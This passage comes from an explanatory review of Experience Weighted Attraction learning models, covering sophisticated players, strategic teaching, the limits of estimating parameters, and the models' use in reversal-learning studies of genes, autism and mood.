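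In self-tuning EWA, φ and δ depend on what each player has experienced, but two players with the same history and the same starting attractions always get the same parameters. The model therefore can't represent lasting differences in how people learn. Such differences probably exist. Camerer and Ho had already found signs of them in coordination games when they allowed for two groups of players. In studies of single-round games, the number of steps ahead a person reasons is also fairly stable from one game to the next.

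Ho, Wang and Camerer (2008), in *Individual Differences in EWA Learning with Partial Payoff Information*, estimated the parameters separately for each player. They studied games in which players know only the set of payoffs an unchosen action might have earned, so they also had to decide what number a player would use for each foregone payoff. They tried three assumptions:

- The player uses the payoff that the action earned the last time the player chose it.
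- The player somehow guesses the true foregone payoff.
- The player averages the payoffs that are still possible given what happened in the round.

For example, suppose an unchosen action would have earned either 2 or 10, depending on a move that the player never sees. The true payoff is 10, and the action earned 4 the last time the player tried it. The three assumptions give foregone payoffs of 4, 10 and 6, so with δ = 0.5 the action receives 2, 5 or 3 units of credit respectively. This difference can change which action the player chooses next.

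All three assumptions improved EWA's predictions. It is a little surprising that the second one helped, since players cannot see the true figure, but experienced players may guess it well enough on average. Because all three helped, the improvement is only weak evidence about what people have in mind when they think about a missed payoff.

The individual estimates fell into two clusters, and neither matched choice reinforcement or belief learning. This is evidence against the objection that intermediate values of δ are averages over a population of pure reinforcers and pure belief learners, because estimating players separately should have revealed those two types. The evidence is limited because a single player makes far fewer choices than all the players in an experiment, and noisy estimates can form clusters by chance or move a pure type away from its true position.

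### Players who expect others to learn

In the guessing contest, suppose the fraction is 0.7 and last round's average was 40, so the winning number was 28. If the other players all learn from that and choose 28, the next winning number will be about 20. An EWA player gives the most credit to 28, while someone who expects the others to learn chooses 20. Camerer and colleagues compare the second player to a soldier who learns to aim ahead of a moving target.

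Sophisticated EWA allows for both kinds of player. A share α (alpha) of the population is sophisticated and the rest are adaptive, meaning that they follow the ordinary EWA rule. Sophisticated players believe that a share α′ of the others are sophisticated like themselves, and α′ need not equal α. Their attraction for an action j is the payoff they expect from it next round:

Aⱼ = Σₖ [ α′ × Pₖ(sophisticated) + (1 − α′) × Pₖ(adaptive) ] × πⱼₖ

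Here πⱼₖ is the payoff of j against the opponents' action k. Pₖ(adaptive) is the probability that an adaptive opponent will play k next round, which the sophisticated player works out from the EWA rule. Pₖ(sophisticated) is the same probability for a sophisticated opponent. It depends on what that opponent expects, so the equations for all the players must be solved together.

The guessing contest shows how α′ works if we ignore random errors and any one player's effect on the average. If a sophisticated player expects a share α′ of players to choose the same number x as they do, and the rest to choose 28, their best choice satisfies x = 0.7 × (α′x + (1 − α′) × 28). This gives x = 19.6 when α′ = 0 and x = 16.2 when α′ = 0.41. When α′ = 1, the equation becomes x = 0.7x, whose only solution is 0, the Nash equilibrium.

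Equilibrium models are special cases of this model. If α and α′ are both 1, all players are sophisticated and know that the others are too, so each responds to the others' actual choice probabilities. With the logit rule, this is quantal response equilibrium, which approaches Nash equilibrium as λ grows without limit. If α is 0, the model is ordinary EWA. The estimates of α and α′ therefore measure how far a group of players is from either extreme.

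Camerer, Ho and Chong estimated the model on a number-guessing experiment with 196 students in Singapore. The students played ten rounds, then another ten with a different fraction in place of 0.7. The researchers call them inexperienced in the first game and experienced in the second. The table gives the estimates with and without sophisticated players.

| | Inexperienced, adaptive only | Inexperienced, both kinds | Experienced, adaptive only | Experienced, both kinds |
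|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ | 0.00 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| δ | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.67 |
| Sophisticated share, α | 0 (fixed) | 0.24 | 0 (fixed) | 0.77 |
| Share they believe in, α′ | 0 (fixed) | 0.00 | 0 (fixed) | 0.41 |
| Log-likelihood, estimation data | −2,155.1 | −2,095.3 | −2,128.9 | −1,908.5 |
| Log-likelihood, hold-out data | −992.5 | −968.2 | −925.1 | −710.3 |

Among inexperienced players, allowing for sophistication raised the log-likelihood by about 60 points on the estimation data and 24 on the hold-out data. Among experienced players, the gains were about 220 and 215. The Bayesian criterion's penalty for two extra parameters is less than eight points, far smaller than either gain on the estimation data.

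The sophisticated players were overconfident in both games. Inexperienced ones acted as if no one else was thinking ahead, and experienced ones put the share of sophisticated players at 41 per cent when it was 77. Camerer and colleagues describe the change between games as learning about learning, because people who have watched one group adapt expect the next group to adapt too. The change may have a simpler explanation. A student who only remembers that the winning numbers kept falling will also choose lower numbers than an adaptive player would, without forming any view of how the others learn.

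When the model includes only adaptive players, the estimate of φ for inexperienced players is zero, as if they remembered nothing beyond the last round. Adding sophisticated players to the model raises the estimate to 0.44. Choices fall steadily in this game, so forgetting old rounds and thinking ahead both lead to lower choices, and a model without foresight can only explain low choices by fast forgetting. Estimates of φ from similar games may be too low for the same reason.

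### Teaching the other player

When sophisticated players meet the same opponents repeatedly, they can give up some payoff now to change what those opponents learn. Camerer and colleagues call this strategic teaching.

Their test uses a borrowing game that Camerer and Keith Weigelt published in 1988. One borrower faces a different lender in each of eight periods, and each lender can see what happened earlier. If the lender refuses to lend, both earn 10. A repaid loan earns 40 for the lender and 60 for the borrower. If the borrower defaults, the lender loses 100 and a normal borrower earns 150. A few "honest" borrowers earn more by repaying, and lenders don't know which kind they face.

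A lender gains on average from making a loan only if the chance of repayment is above 79 per cent. A normal borrower who defaults on the first loan and never gets another earns 150 + 7 × 10 = 220 over the eight periods. One who repays seven loans and defaults on the eighth earns 7 × 60 + 150 = 570. A borrower can therefore earn more by repaying early loans if this leads later lenders to lend.

Standard game theory explains this through the honest borrowers. Normal borrowers imitate them to keep their reputation, and lenders revise the odds that a borrower is honest after every repayment. Play in the experiments roughly matches this prediction, although people seem unlikely to do such delicate calculations in their heads. With experience, lenders nearly always lend in early periods and rarely lend in the last two, when borrowers usually default.

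In the teaching model, lenders follow self-tuning EWA instead of reasoning about borrowers' honesty, and they treat the loans they have watched as if they had made them. In period 5 of the seventeenth sequence, for example, a lender learns from periods 1 to 4 of that sequence and, with a weight that the researchers estimate, from period 5 of the sixteen earlier sequences. Some borrowers are adaptive too. The others are teachers, who forecast how lenders would respond to each possible plan of repaying and defaulting over the remaining periods, and favour actions that begin the plan with the highest total payoff.

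Camerer and colleagues estimated the share of teachers at 89 per cent and the weight on earlier sequences at 0.93. The teaching model correctly predicted 75.8 per cent of 2,894 hold-out choices, against 72.3 per cent for a form of quantal response equilibrium adapted to this game. The log-likelihoods were −1,468 and −1,544, equivalent to geometric mean probabilities of 0.60 and 0.59 for the choices people made. The teaching model did better in six of the eight sessions.

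That lead is narrow, and the stronger argument for teaching is how the equilibrium model reached its score. The model fitted best when lenders believed that 91 per cent of normal borrowers would act honestly, whereas earlier studies estimated 10 to 20 per cent. This amounts to assuming that borrowers like to repay, so the model missed the sharp rise in defaults in the last two periods. The teaching model predicted the rise but underestimated defaults in the last period.

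A larger study, *A learning-based model of repeated games with incomplete information* (2006), covers 28 sessions of trust games and entry games. In an entry game, an established firm may fight early rivals at a loss to discourage later ones. A learning model with sophisticated players fitted these sessions much better than standard equilibrium models. Most players who stayed for the whole sequence, such as the borrowers, were sophisticated. Those who took part only briefly became more sophisticated with experience.

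## Can the parameters be trusted? Tests on simulated players

Camerer and Ho's estimates suggest that people give foregone payoffs about half the weight of received ones. Researchers can't check this figure directly, because nobody knows how those people really learned, but they can test the estimation method on simulated players. They choose a rule and its parameter values, have a computer play the game by that rule, and fit the model to the computer's choices as if a person had made them. If the fitting returns the original values, the method can recover the parameters. In a harder test, researchers simulate players with several different rules and see whether the fitting identifies the right one.

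These tests are easier than fitting data from real people, because simulated players follow one of the candidate rules exactly and people probably don't. A method that fails the tests therefore can't be relied on with real data.

*An Evaluation of Econometric Models of Adaptive Learning* (Salmon, 2001) tested four statistical approaches to identifying how people learn in normal form games. All four had difficulty telling the learning rules apart. In a follow-up, *Evidence for Learning to Learn Behavior in Normal Form Games*, Salmon says the usual tests have little power to reject wrong models. A new experiment, designed to get around this problem, suggested that people change their decision rule over time. If so, a single set of parameters for a whole session averages over phases in which people learned differently.

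### When the choices hold too little information

Suppose a player finds the best action in the third round and keeps choosing it for the remaining 27. Someone who forgets quickly and someone who never forgets could both make these choices, and a researcher can infer almost nothing about φ or δ from them.

Cabrales and García-Fontes (2000), in *Estimating learning models from experimental data*, measured how much this matters for EWA. They simulated 14 players, each with their own parameters, who were randomly matched to play a two-action coordination game. They then estimated φ, δ and λ for each player separately, and repeated the exercise 200 times. The table shows the average maximum likelihood estimates for three of the players, and how often the search for the best values failed in the short game.

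| True φ, δ, λ | Average estimates from 30 rounds | Failed searches out of 200 | Average estimates from 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.17, 0.28, 1.00 | 80 | 0.20, 0.20, 0.61 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.33, 0.54, 0.89 | 65 | 0.49, 0.49, 0.50 |
| 0.7, 0.7, 0.4 | 0.28, 0.60, 0.68 | 131 | 0.69, 0.69, 0.41 |

With 1,000 rounds, the method worked almost perfectly. With 30 rounds, a common length for an experiment, it often produced no estimates, and those it did produce overstated how forgetful players were and how strongly they responded to payoffs. Using 50 or 100 rounds helped little, and the estimates looked reasonably precise only from around 500. Even then, Cabrales and García-Fontes had fixed ρ and N(0), because they could not estimate them with any reasonable precision.

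The estimates of δ are better on average than those of the other parameters, which is somewhat reassuring because δ distinguishes the older accounts of learning from one another. But an average over 200 simulations doesn't show how much individual estimates vary, and a researcher studying one real player has only one estimate.

Cabrales and García-Fontes attribute the error in λ to the fact that estimates can be too high by much more than they can be too low. Suppose a player chooses ten times between two actions whose payoffs differ by 1, and the true λ is 0.4. On average the player picks the better action six times. If by chance the player picks it nine times, the estimate of λ is 2.2. If the player picks it only three times, the best-fitting λ is negative, which makes no sense in a learning model, so the estimate is set to zero. The estimate can therefore be far above the true value but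 at most 0.4 below it, which makes the average too high. They suspect that this also causes the low estimates of φ, since the product of φ and λ shows no large bias.

The accuracy of the estimates depends on the game as well as its length. In a second game, which players could solve by ruling out inferior actions, the estimates of φ were 0.62 to 0.66 even after 1,000 rounds, when the true value was 0.7. Players in such a game soon stop varying their choices.

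In matching pennies, by contrast, play keeps varying, but if both players randomise almost evenly, the variation has little to do with their experience. Ichimura and Bracht (2001), in *Estimation of Learning Models on Experimental Game Data*, point out that exact equilibrium play in this game is the same as EWA with λ = 0. Attractions then have no effect on choices, so no amount of data can reveal how the player updates them.

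The difficulty is almost as bad near equilibrium. In the logit rule, a received payoff moves choices in proportion to λ, and a foregone payoff in proportion to λ times δ. A player with λ = 0.02 and δ = 0.5 therefore responds to foregone payoffs as much as one with λ = 0.01 and δ = 1, and the two differ only in their response to received payoffs. If attractions start equal, N is 1 and the other action would have paid nothing, receiving 4 raises the first player's chance of repeating the action from 0.50 to 0.52 and the second player's to 0.51. Telling those two probabilities apart takes roughly 10,000 choices. Ichimura and Bracht found that the likelihood hardly changed across combinations of λ and δ with the same product, and they suggest that matching pennies may be the wrong game for deciding between choice reinforcement and belief learning.

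A more surprising failure comes from auctions. James and Reagle (2008), in *Experience Weighted Attraction in the First Price Auction and Becker Degroot Marschak*, simulated EWA bidders to study a puzzle about risk. In a first-price sealed-bid auction, the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid. People bid more than a risk-neutral bidder would, which economists usually interpret as caution. In the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure, a person names a price for a lottery ticket and the experimenter draws a random price. If the person's price is higher, they play the lottery; otherwise they receive the random price in cash. People name high prices here too, but this looks like a taste for risk. James and Reagle (2013), in *Recoverability of Parameters from Learning Models*, report that bidders with δ near 0 and φ near 1 reproduce both patterns without any attitude to risk.

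That explanation would be more convincing if researchers could estimate δ and φ from real bids and find those values. To see whether such estimates are possible, James and Reagle gave simulated bidders with different parameters the same sequence of 50 auctions and tested whether their choice probabilities differed from those of a benchmark bidder with δ, φ and κ all equal to 1. In the first-price auction, a bidder with δ = 0, φ = 0.4 and κ = 0 was statistically indistinguishable from the benchmark, even though its rule is about as different from the benchmark's as EWA allows. In the lottery procedure with κ = 1, no combination of δ and φ was distinguishable from the benchmark.

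They also ran the reverse test, giving bidders with identical parameters different random draws in 999 trials. In the lottery procedure, the test classified the bidders as different every time for most parameter settings. This result is less damaging than the first, because maximum likelihood uses the draws each bidder actually saw, so differences in luck need not distort the estimates. The first test, however, compared probabilities only at the end of 50 auctions, and the sequence of bids before then might contain more information.

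If two sets of parameters imply the same choices in a game, researchers can still use either one to predict the next round equally well. But the wrong set can mislead them if they draw psychological conclusions from it, or use it to predict behavior in another game where the two sets imply different choices.

### When players differ

One remedy for short games is to combine the choices of many players and estimate a single set of parameters for all of them. Wilcox (2006), in *Theories of Learning in Games and Heterogeneity Bias*, showed that when players have different parameters, this can produce a severe bias, which tends to favour choice reinforcement over belief learning. The bias affects both comparisons of the two models' fit and estimates of how much each contributes to a blend.

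Two imagined players, Ann and Ben, show how this can happen. They play the two-action game from the earlier worked example, where X pays 2 against Left and 3 against Right, and Y pays 4 against Left and 1 against Right. Both are pure belief learners (δ = 1, κ = 0) with λ = 1. They differ only in memory, with φ = 1 for Ann, who never forgets, and φ = 0.5 for Ben. Both have watched their opponents play Left 17 times and then Right three times.

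Ann puts the chance of Left at 85 per cent and so chooses X with probability 0.20. Ben, who hardly remembers the earlier rounds, puts it at about 12 per cent and chooses X with probability 0.82. If the opponents play Right again, Ann chooses X in the next round with probability 0.22 and Ben with probability 0.85.

Suppose a researcher has data on many players like Ann and many like Ben but doesn't know which are which. Of those who chose X in the first of these two rounds, 73 per cent choose it again in the second, while 34 per cent of those who chose Y switch to X. A pooled belief-learning model cannot reproduce this gap, because its attractions depend only on what the opponents did. All the players saw their opponents do the same thing, so the model gives everyone the same chance of choosing X.

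Lowering δ solves the researcher's problem. When the opponents play Right, X has a payoff of 3 and Y has a payoff of 1. With δ = 0.5, a player who chose X credits X with 3 and Y with 0.5, while a player who chose Y credits X with 1.5 and Y with 1. The first player now leans more strongly towards X than the second, which matches the data. The estimate of δ falls below 1, which looks like reinforcement, even though every player in the sample gives foregone payoffs full weight. It falls because a player's last choice is a clue to what kind of player they are, and a lower δ lets the model fit that difference between players.

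Hold-out prediction doesn't reveal this mistake. New players will also include Anns and Bens, and their past choices will also give evidence of which they are, so the model with the wrong δ will still predict better than pooled belief learning. This may explain some of EWA's advantage over belief learning in the earlier comparisons. Its advantage over choice reinforcement is more secure, because the bias favours choice reinforcement. Ho, Wang and Camerer avoid pooling by estimating each player separately, but they face the problem of short games instead.

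In *Learning and Equilibrium*, their review of learning theory, Fudenberg and Levine (2009) say little about attempts to estimate people's learning rules. They give lack of space as the main reason, but also cite the findings of Salmon and Wilcox.

### Adding ten to every payoff

As the nine-player game showed, the effect of δ can depend heavily on where zero lies on the payoff scale. In the first round of the worked example, the player with δ = 0.5 received 2 from X and would have received 4 from Y. The experience weight was 1.9 and the two attractions were equal, so the player repeated X with probability 0.50.

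If we add 10 to both payoffs, Y would still have paid 2 more than X, but the attraction of X is now 12 ÷ 1.9 = 6.32, and that of Y is 0.5 × 14 ÷ 1.9 = 3.68. The probability of repeating X rises to 0.93. Subtracting 2 from both original payoffs instead lowers it to 0.37.

For any constant c, the attraction of the chosen action rises by c ÷ N and that of an unchosen action by δc ÷ N. The gap between them therefore changes by

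(1 − δ) × c ÷ N.

With δ = 0.5, c = 10 and N = 1.9, this term is 2.63, and the logit rule with λ = 1 multiplies the odds of repeating X by exp(2.63), or about 14. It is zero when δ = 1, as in belief learning.

Each choice adds a bonus of (1 − δ)c, which is then multiplied by φ every round. A positive c therefore acts like a habit, favouring the choices the player has made most often and most recently. If the player chooses Y in the second round, the bonus for X has faded from 5 to 4.5 and Y gets a new bonus of 5. The experience weight is now 2.71, so the constant lowers X's attraction relative to Y's by 0.5/2.71, or 0.18.

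Xie (2019) proves when adding a constant to payoffs leaves choices unchanged for a broad family of learning rules, in the Bank of Canada working paper *Monetary Payoff and Utility Function in Adaptive Learning Models*. This happens only if players weight received and foregone payoffs equally and let the attractions of chosen and unchosen actions fade at the same rate. EWA always meets the second condition but meets the first only at δ = 1.

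The experimenter sets the money payoffs, but this doesn't settle which constant to add to them, because players learn from payoffs as they feel them. A person who came to the laboratory expecting to earn about 20 euros may feel a payoff of zero, or even a small positive one, as a failure. Treating money as utility (the value a person places on an outcome) assumes that zero euros is exactly the border between success and failure. Subtracting the smallest payoff, as Camerer and colleagues do, puts the border at that payoff instead, but neither choice is based on evidence about the players. Separate measurements of attitudes to risk don't help, because adding a constant to someone's utility doesn't change which gambles they prefer.

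To see how much the wrong assumption matters, Xie simulated 1,000 EWA players in pairs for 50 rounds. Each could take a safe $4 or a risky option that paid $9 if the partner also took it and $1 otherwise. Their utility was the square root of the payoff, and the true δ was 0.5.

| What the researcher assumes about utility | Average estimate of δ | Standard deviation over 100 simulations |
|---|---|---|
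| The true square root | 0.50 | 0.016 |
| Equal to the money | 0.39 | 0.013 |
| The square root plus 2 | 0.72 | 0.009 |
| Unknown, estimated with the other parameters | 0.50 | 0.034 |

The wrong estimates are very precise, so a large sample would make a researcher more confident in them without bringing them closer to the true values. But the estimates of φ barely moved.

Xie then returned to the Bonn experiments and estimated utility along with the learning rule, using only the 463 of 864 players whose choices clearly responded to what their opponents had done. These players were risk averse and got negative utility from a payoff of zero. With utility estimated, the best-fitting EWA model had a δ of 0.78.

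The estimate of δ, the weight on foregone payoffs, also depends on EWA's assumption that all attractions fade at the same rate. When Xie let the rates differ, chosen actions kept 92 per cent of their attraction each round and unchosen ones only 25 per cent, while δ rose to between 2.6 and 3.2, depending on whether the foregone payoff was smaller or larger than the received one. Xie interprets this as people judging the action they are using by its long record and the alternative mostly by how it would have done in the latest round. The more general model fitted better by 1,000 points of log-likelihood, and it also did better when Xie estimated it on one type of game and predicted the other. But over some 92,600 choices, that improvement in fit raised the predicted probability of a typical choice by only about 1 per cent, while δ went from less than 1 to around 3. This is a strong reason not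 to treat an estimate of δ as a measurement of how much attention people pay to missed payoffs.

Experimenters could also use the added constant to test belief learning, by running the same game with two groups and making every payoff a few euros higher for the second. Belief learning predicts no difference in behaviour, whereas EWA with δ below 1 predicts that the second group will repeat its choices more often. A difference between the groups would be evidence against belief learning that doesn't depend on estimating any parameters.

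### Experiments that can recover the parameters

Xie says that Salmon's simulations used 40 players, and argues that recent experiments, with around 1,000, are large enough to estimate the parameters reliably. The table above supports this for players who all share the same parameters, but doesn't cover players whose parameters differ.

For a fixed total number of choices, adding players usually improves the estimates more than adding rounds. Ichimura and Bracht compared simulations of five pairs playing 40 rounds with simulations of one pair playing 200. The estimates varied less with five pairs in 16 of 24 comparisons. The gain was largest for the starting attractions, because each player has only one first round and the influence of these attractions soon fades. For λ, one pair playing 200 rounds was slightly better. These simulations covered only choice reinforcement, so they don't show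 which design is better for δ.

Ichimura and Bracht also found that estimating parameters from one choice at a time gave much steadier results than matching the simulated path of a whole game. The path-matching estimates of φ and λ varied 1.5 to 3.3 times as much on average. Some of the disagreement between researchers who use the two methods on real data may therefore be noise.

In coordination games, extra rounds can be almost useless, since a group that has settled on one equilibrium produces no further information. Worse, a group that happens to stay near its starting point looks as if its members respond very strongly to payoffs, whatever their true λ. The only solution is to add more groups, which may settle on other equilibria. Using several versions of a game with different payoffs also helps, particularly for separating δ from the utility of money.

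Researchers can account for differences between players by assuming that each player's parameters come from a common distribution, and estimating that distribution instead of one value for everyone or a separate value for each person. Cabrales and García-Fontes tested this method on ten simulated experiments of 30 rounds each, letting one parameter vary between players. The average estimates were almost exactly right, but the estimated spread of that parameter was still imprecise and 62 of the 200 searches failed. They warned that assuming the wrong kind of distribution could cause serious bias. Wilcox found, however, that even with the wrong kind of distribution, the method greatly reduces the bias that comes from estimating one value for everyone.

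Hierarchical Bayesian fitting, now common in psychology, develops the same idea. It estimates the group's distribution and each person's parameters together, and it pulls a person's estimate further towards the group when their choices provide less information. Suppose the players in a study have an average δ of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.15, and one player's choices point to 0.9 with a standard error of 0.3. The combined estimate is about 0.58. If the player had made many more choices and the standard error were 0.05, it would be 0.86. Pulling estimates towards the group prevents short games from producing extreme individual values, but it also makes people look more alike than they are.

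Many modellers now routinely run a recovery check. Before collecting data, they simulate players in the planned experiment, fit the model to the simulated choices and compare the estimates with the true values. After fitting the real data, they may repeat the check with parameter values like those they estimated. The check takes little effort, and it would show that a design with 30 rounds per player gives poor estimates. But it can miss a wrong assumption that the researcher makes in both the simulation and the fitting. A researcher who treats money as utility at both stages could recover δ accurately and have no warning that, for players who value payoffs differently, the estimate would be 0.39 when the true value is 0.5. Simulating players under one assumption about utility and fitting them under another would reveal the problem.

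## Single-person tasks, brain measurements and field data

Camerer and Ho designed EWA to model people playing games against one another, but many recent studies use it to model one person learning alone. Psychologists fit a reduced version to people's choices between two pictures on a screen, then compare the fitted parameter values between people with different genes, ages and symptoms. Other researchers have fitted EWA to the choices of supermarket shoppers, wild monkeys and people playing games in a brain scanner.

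### A choice that reverses without warning

In a probabilistic reversal-learning task, a person repeatedly chooses between two options, one of which is usually better, until the two swap roles without warning. den Ouden, Daw and colleagues (2013), in *Dissociable Effects of Dopamine and Serotonin on Reversal Learning*, used 80 trials with a blue and a yellow picture. The better picture brought a smiling face 70 per cent of the time and an angry or sad face the other 30 per cent. These probabilities were reversed for the worse picture. After 40 trials the pictures swapped roles. Participants knew that this could happen, but not how often.

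A good learner has to ignore an occasional angry face from the better picture but notice when a run of them means that it has become the worse one. Two angry faces in a row come up 9 per cent of the time for the better picture and 49 per cent of the time for the worse one, so even a careful person needs several trials to be sure. Psychologists count how often people switch straight after a punishment (lose-shift), how often they repeat a rewarded choice (win-stay), and how many perseverative errors they make, which are runs of two or more wrong choices after the reversal.

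For this task, den Ouden and colleagues updated only the picture that the person chose, c. If r(t) is the outcome, the two steps are

- Experience weight: N꜀(t) = ρ × N꜀(t−1) + 1
- Attraction: A꜀(t) = ( φ × N꜀(t−1) × A꜀(t−1) + r(t) ) ÷ N꜀(t)

and the logit rule then gives the choice probabilities. Foregone payoffs have gone, and δ with them. Each option has its own experience weight, which grows only when the person chooses that option. The unchosen option keeps its attraction and its weight unchanged, whereas in the original rule every attraction fades in every round.

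Because the attractions of unchosen options don't change, this version contains Q-learning as a special case, which the original does not. When ρ = 0, the experience weight is always 1, and the new attraction is the outcome plus φ times the old attraction. This is the Rescorla–Wagner rule with a learning rate of 1 − φ, apart from a constant factor in the attractions that λ can absorb. But this version no longer contains belief learning, which the 1999 model was meant to combine with choice reinforcement. Crawley, Zhang and colleagues (2020) therefore gave it a separate name, EWA-DL, for "dynamic learning rate", in *Modeling flexible behavior in childhood to adulthood shows age-dependent learning mechanisms*.

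### Why a high ρ delays the switch

The new name is easiest to understand when ρ equals φ. Learning about each picture then slows as experience with that picture accumulates, much as learning slows overall in the original model with κ = 0. With a constant learning rate, someone who quickly finds the better picture should also quickly leave it after the reversal. Den Ouden and colleagues needed a model in which someone could do well before the reversal and badly after it.

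Suppose a reward counts as +1, a punishment counts as −1, φ = 0.6, and every weight starts at 1. Two people each try yellow once and get punished. They then choose blue, which is rewarded every time, until its weight has settled. After that, blue is always punished.

| ρ | Yellow | Blue before the reversal | After 1 punishment | After 2 | After 3 | After very many |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | 2.50 | 0.50 | −0.70 | −1.42 | −2.50 |
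| 0.9 | −0.53 | 0.25 | 0.05 | −0.07 | −0.14 | −0.25 |

The first person prefers yellow after three punishments. The second never does through punishments alone, because blue's weight has reached 10, so each punishment lowers its attraction by only a tenth of a point, while yellow still has a low attraction from when its own weight was small. The second person would have to try yellow at random, and one rewarded try would raise its attraction to 0.15, enough to make it the preferred color.

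ρ changes the scale of a much-used option's attraction relative to that of a neglected one. Psychologists often describe it loosely as reliance on past experience, but for any one picture, an outcome from five choices ago counts φ⁵ as much as the latest one, whatever ρ is. The claim by den Ouden and colleagues that a learner with ρ = 1 weights all trials equally is true only if φ is also 1.

The reduced version also allows ρ to exceed φ, which Camerer and Ho's model rules out because it sets ρ = (1 − κ)φ. In the sample of den Ouden and colleagues, the median φ was 0.33 and the median ρ was 0.62, so ρ must have exceeded φ for at least some participants. At those two values, the attraction of a picture that brings a reward every time peaks at 0.66 and then falls to 0.57 with repetition. This is odd behavior for a model of reinforcement, and it is a reason not to apply estimates of ρ from this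 literature to games.

### Two genes and 682 people

den Ouden and colleagues wanted to know whether dopamine and serotonin, two of the brain's chemical messengers, do different jobs in learning. They gave the task online to 810 healthy adults and analysed the 682 who had complete data and had performed the task properly. They compared people with different versions of two genes, DAT1 and SERT, which code for the proteins that clear dopamine and serotonin away after release.

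People with two copies of the long version of the serotonin gene switched more often straight after a punishment, whether the angry face was misleading or correctly signalled a wrong choice. The serotonin gene did not affect perseveration. The dopamine gene, DAT1, did not affect switching after punishment, but people with more copies of its 9R variant made more perseverative errors. Among the 40 or so people with two copies of 9R, those who had chosen best before the reversal persevered most after it. Among people with two copies of the more common 10R variant, this relationship was weak and in the opposite direction.

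To explain the dopamine result, den Ouden and colleagues fitted each person's choices with the reduced EWA and with a rival that has separate learning rates for rewards and punishments. They estimated that EWA better described about 69 per cent of people and the rival about 31 per cent. In the EWA fits, ρ rose with the number of 9R copies, but φ and λ did not vary with it. None of the rival's parameters varied with the dopamine gene. Choices simulated from the fitted values showed the same link between the dopamine gene and perseveration, with no difference before the reversal. None of EWA's parameters varied with the serotonin gene, and the reduced EWA needs an extra parameter for switching after losses to reproduce that gene's effect.

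Both effects are small. The serotonin gene accounted for 1.7 per cent of the variation in lose-shift behaviour, and the main effect of the dopamine gene on perseveration works out at about 0.7 per cent. Many associations between a single common gene and behaviour have failed to replicate in larger samples, so effects of this size need an independent check. The direction of the dopamine effect is also hard to interpret, because it is unclear whether the 9R variant increases or decreases dopamine activity. With only two pictures, continuing to choose the old one looks the same as failing to learn about the new one, so den Ouden and colleagues recommend a task with a third option.

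The recovery problems in short games apply here too, since three parameters were estimated from only 80 choices per person. Random noise in the estimates would mostly hide a genetic difference. But if errors in ρ, φ and λ tend to offset one another, a true difference in one parameter could appear as a difference in another.

### A different winner at each age

Crawley and colleagues gave a slightly easier task, with 80:20 feedback, to 572 people aged 6 to 30, 321 of whom had an autism diagnosis. Autistic participants chose the better picture 69 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent for the others, and made more perseverative errors.

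The study compared the reduced EWA with the reward–punishment model, which had done worse in the dopamine study, and with a counterfactual model. The counterfactual model updates the values of both pictures after every trial, treating the unchosen picture as if it had brought the opposite outcome. If blue brings an angry face, yellow's value rises as if yellow had brought a smile.

| Age group | Best model | Largest or clearest difference in autistic participants |
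|---|---|---|
| Children, 6–11 | Counterfactual | Higher learning rate (0.26 against 0.19) |
| Adolescents, 12–17 | Reward–punishment | Lower λ (1.49 against 2.54) and slower learning from rewards |
| Adults, 18–30 | Reduced EWA | Lower φ (0.52 against 0.59) and higher ρ (0.38 against 0.31) |

The models ranked in the same order in autistic and non-autistic participants. The adult result agrees with the dopamine study, whose participants were 26 years old on average. But the reward–punishment model ranked first when all ages were pooled, so whether EWA ranks first depends on which participants the researcher groups together.

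The children's result bears on the original EWA because the counterfactual model gives full weight to a foregone payoff that the child infers, so it closely resembles belief learning, with δ = 1. Psychologists dropped δ because participants never see what the other picture would have brought, but participants can guess this in a task where one picture is good exactly when the other is bad. None of the three models allows a partial weight on that guess, so the comparison doesn't show whether a version of EWA that kept δ would have fit best at more than one age.

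Crawley and colleagues confirmed that their method could identify each model from simulated data. This makes it more believable that a different model fit each age group best, but having different models makes the groups harder to compare. Autistic children appear to learn too fast, autistic adolescents to choose too randomly, and autistic adults to forget too quickly and build up too much experience weight. These descriptions come from different models, so the study can't show how any one of these quantities changes as people grow up.

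Among autistic adults, those with a higher ρ had more repetitive behaviours, such as insisting on sameness, according to interviews with their parents (a correlation of 0.28 in 116 people). This is weak evidence that ρ would be useful to clinicians, because the correlation is modest and perseverative errors, which can be counted without a model, correlated about as strongly with the same measure (0.29). The difference in ρ between autistic and other adults also disappeared when Crawley and colleagues adjusted for IQ, though the difference in φ remained.

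### Depressive symptoms and anxious traits

Ogishima, Maeda and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of Depressive Symptoms, Feelings, and Interoception on Reward-Based Decision-Making*, gave a similar task to 52 Japanese students and fitted the reduced EWA to the 40 trials after the reversal. They report how well it fitted but give no such figure for any other model, so the study can't count as evidence for EWA.

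Students with more depressive symptoms tended to have a lower λ, meaning more random choices, but the correlation of about −0.24 was not statistically significant. The correlation between symptoms and ρ was close to zero. λ had a stronger negative correlation with feeling depressed at the time of the test (−0.42). This was one of 18 correlations between the three parameters and six measures. Three were significant at the 5 per cent level, and chance alone would produce about one. Only the correlation between λ and feeling depressed would remain significant after a strict correction for the number of tests.

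Ogishima and colleagues had planned to test the direction of cause by trying to make half the students more aware of their bodily sensations, using feedback on sweat-gland activity, and seeing whether their choices became less random. The training did not change awareness, so they had only correlations from the first test. Low mood may make choices erratic, but repeatedly getting the task wrong may also lower a student's mood, and tiredness could cause both.

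McCoy and Lawson (2025), in *The relationship between anxious traits and learning about changes in stochasticity*, controlled the conditions of learning. Each participant completed four blocks of 135 trials, each with either three or seven reversals and either more or less reliable feedback. McCoy and Lawson ran the experiment with 80 people and then again with 160, after preregistering their plans. They model learning with separate rates for good and bad outcomes, as the reward–punishment model does, instead of an experience weight.

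In both experiments people learned faster from punishments when reversals were more frequent, but only if the feedback was fairly reliable. The reduced EWA would have trouble explaining this result because its experience weight starts at 1 and can only grow or stay level, so a person's learning never speeds up again during a session, however often the pictures swap. Self-tuning EWA has a formula for φ that responds to surprise and was designed for that situation, but the psychologists' version does not include it.

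The findings on anxiety differed between the two experiments. In the first, more anxious people showed a larger increase in switching after losses when feedback became less reliable. In the second, anxiety was instead related to how often people repeated a rewarded choice, and this relationship depended on both the reversals and the reliability of the feedback. McCoy and Lawson trust the second experiment more because it was larger and better balanced. Since a result from 80 people changed this much, correlations from 52 students deserve little confidence until someone replicates them.

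### Two learning signals in the scanner

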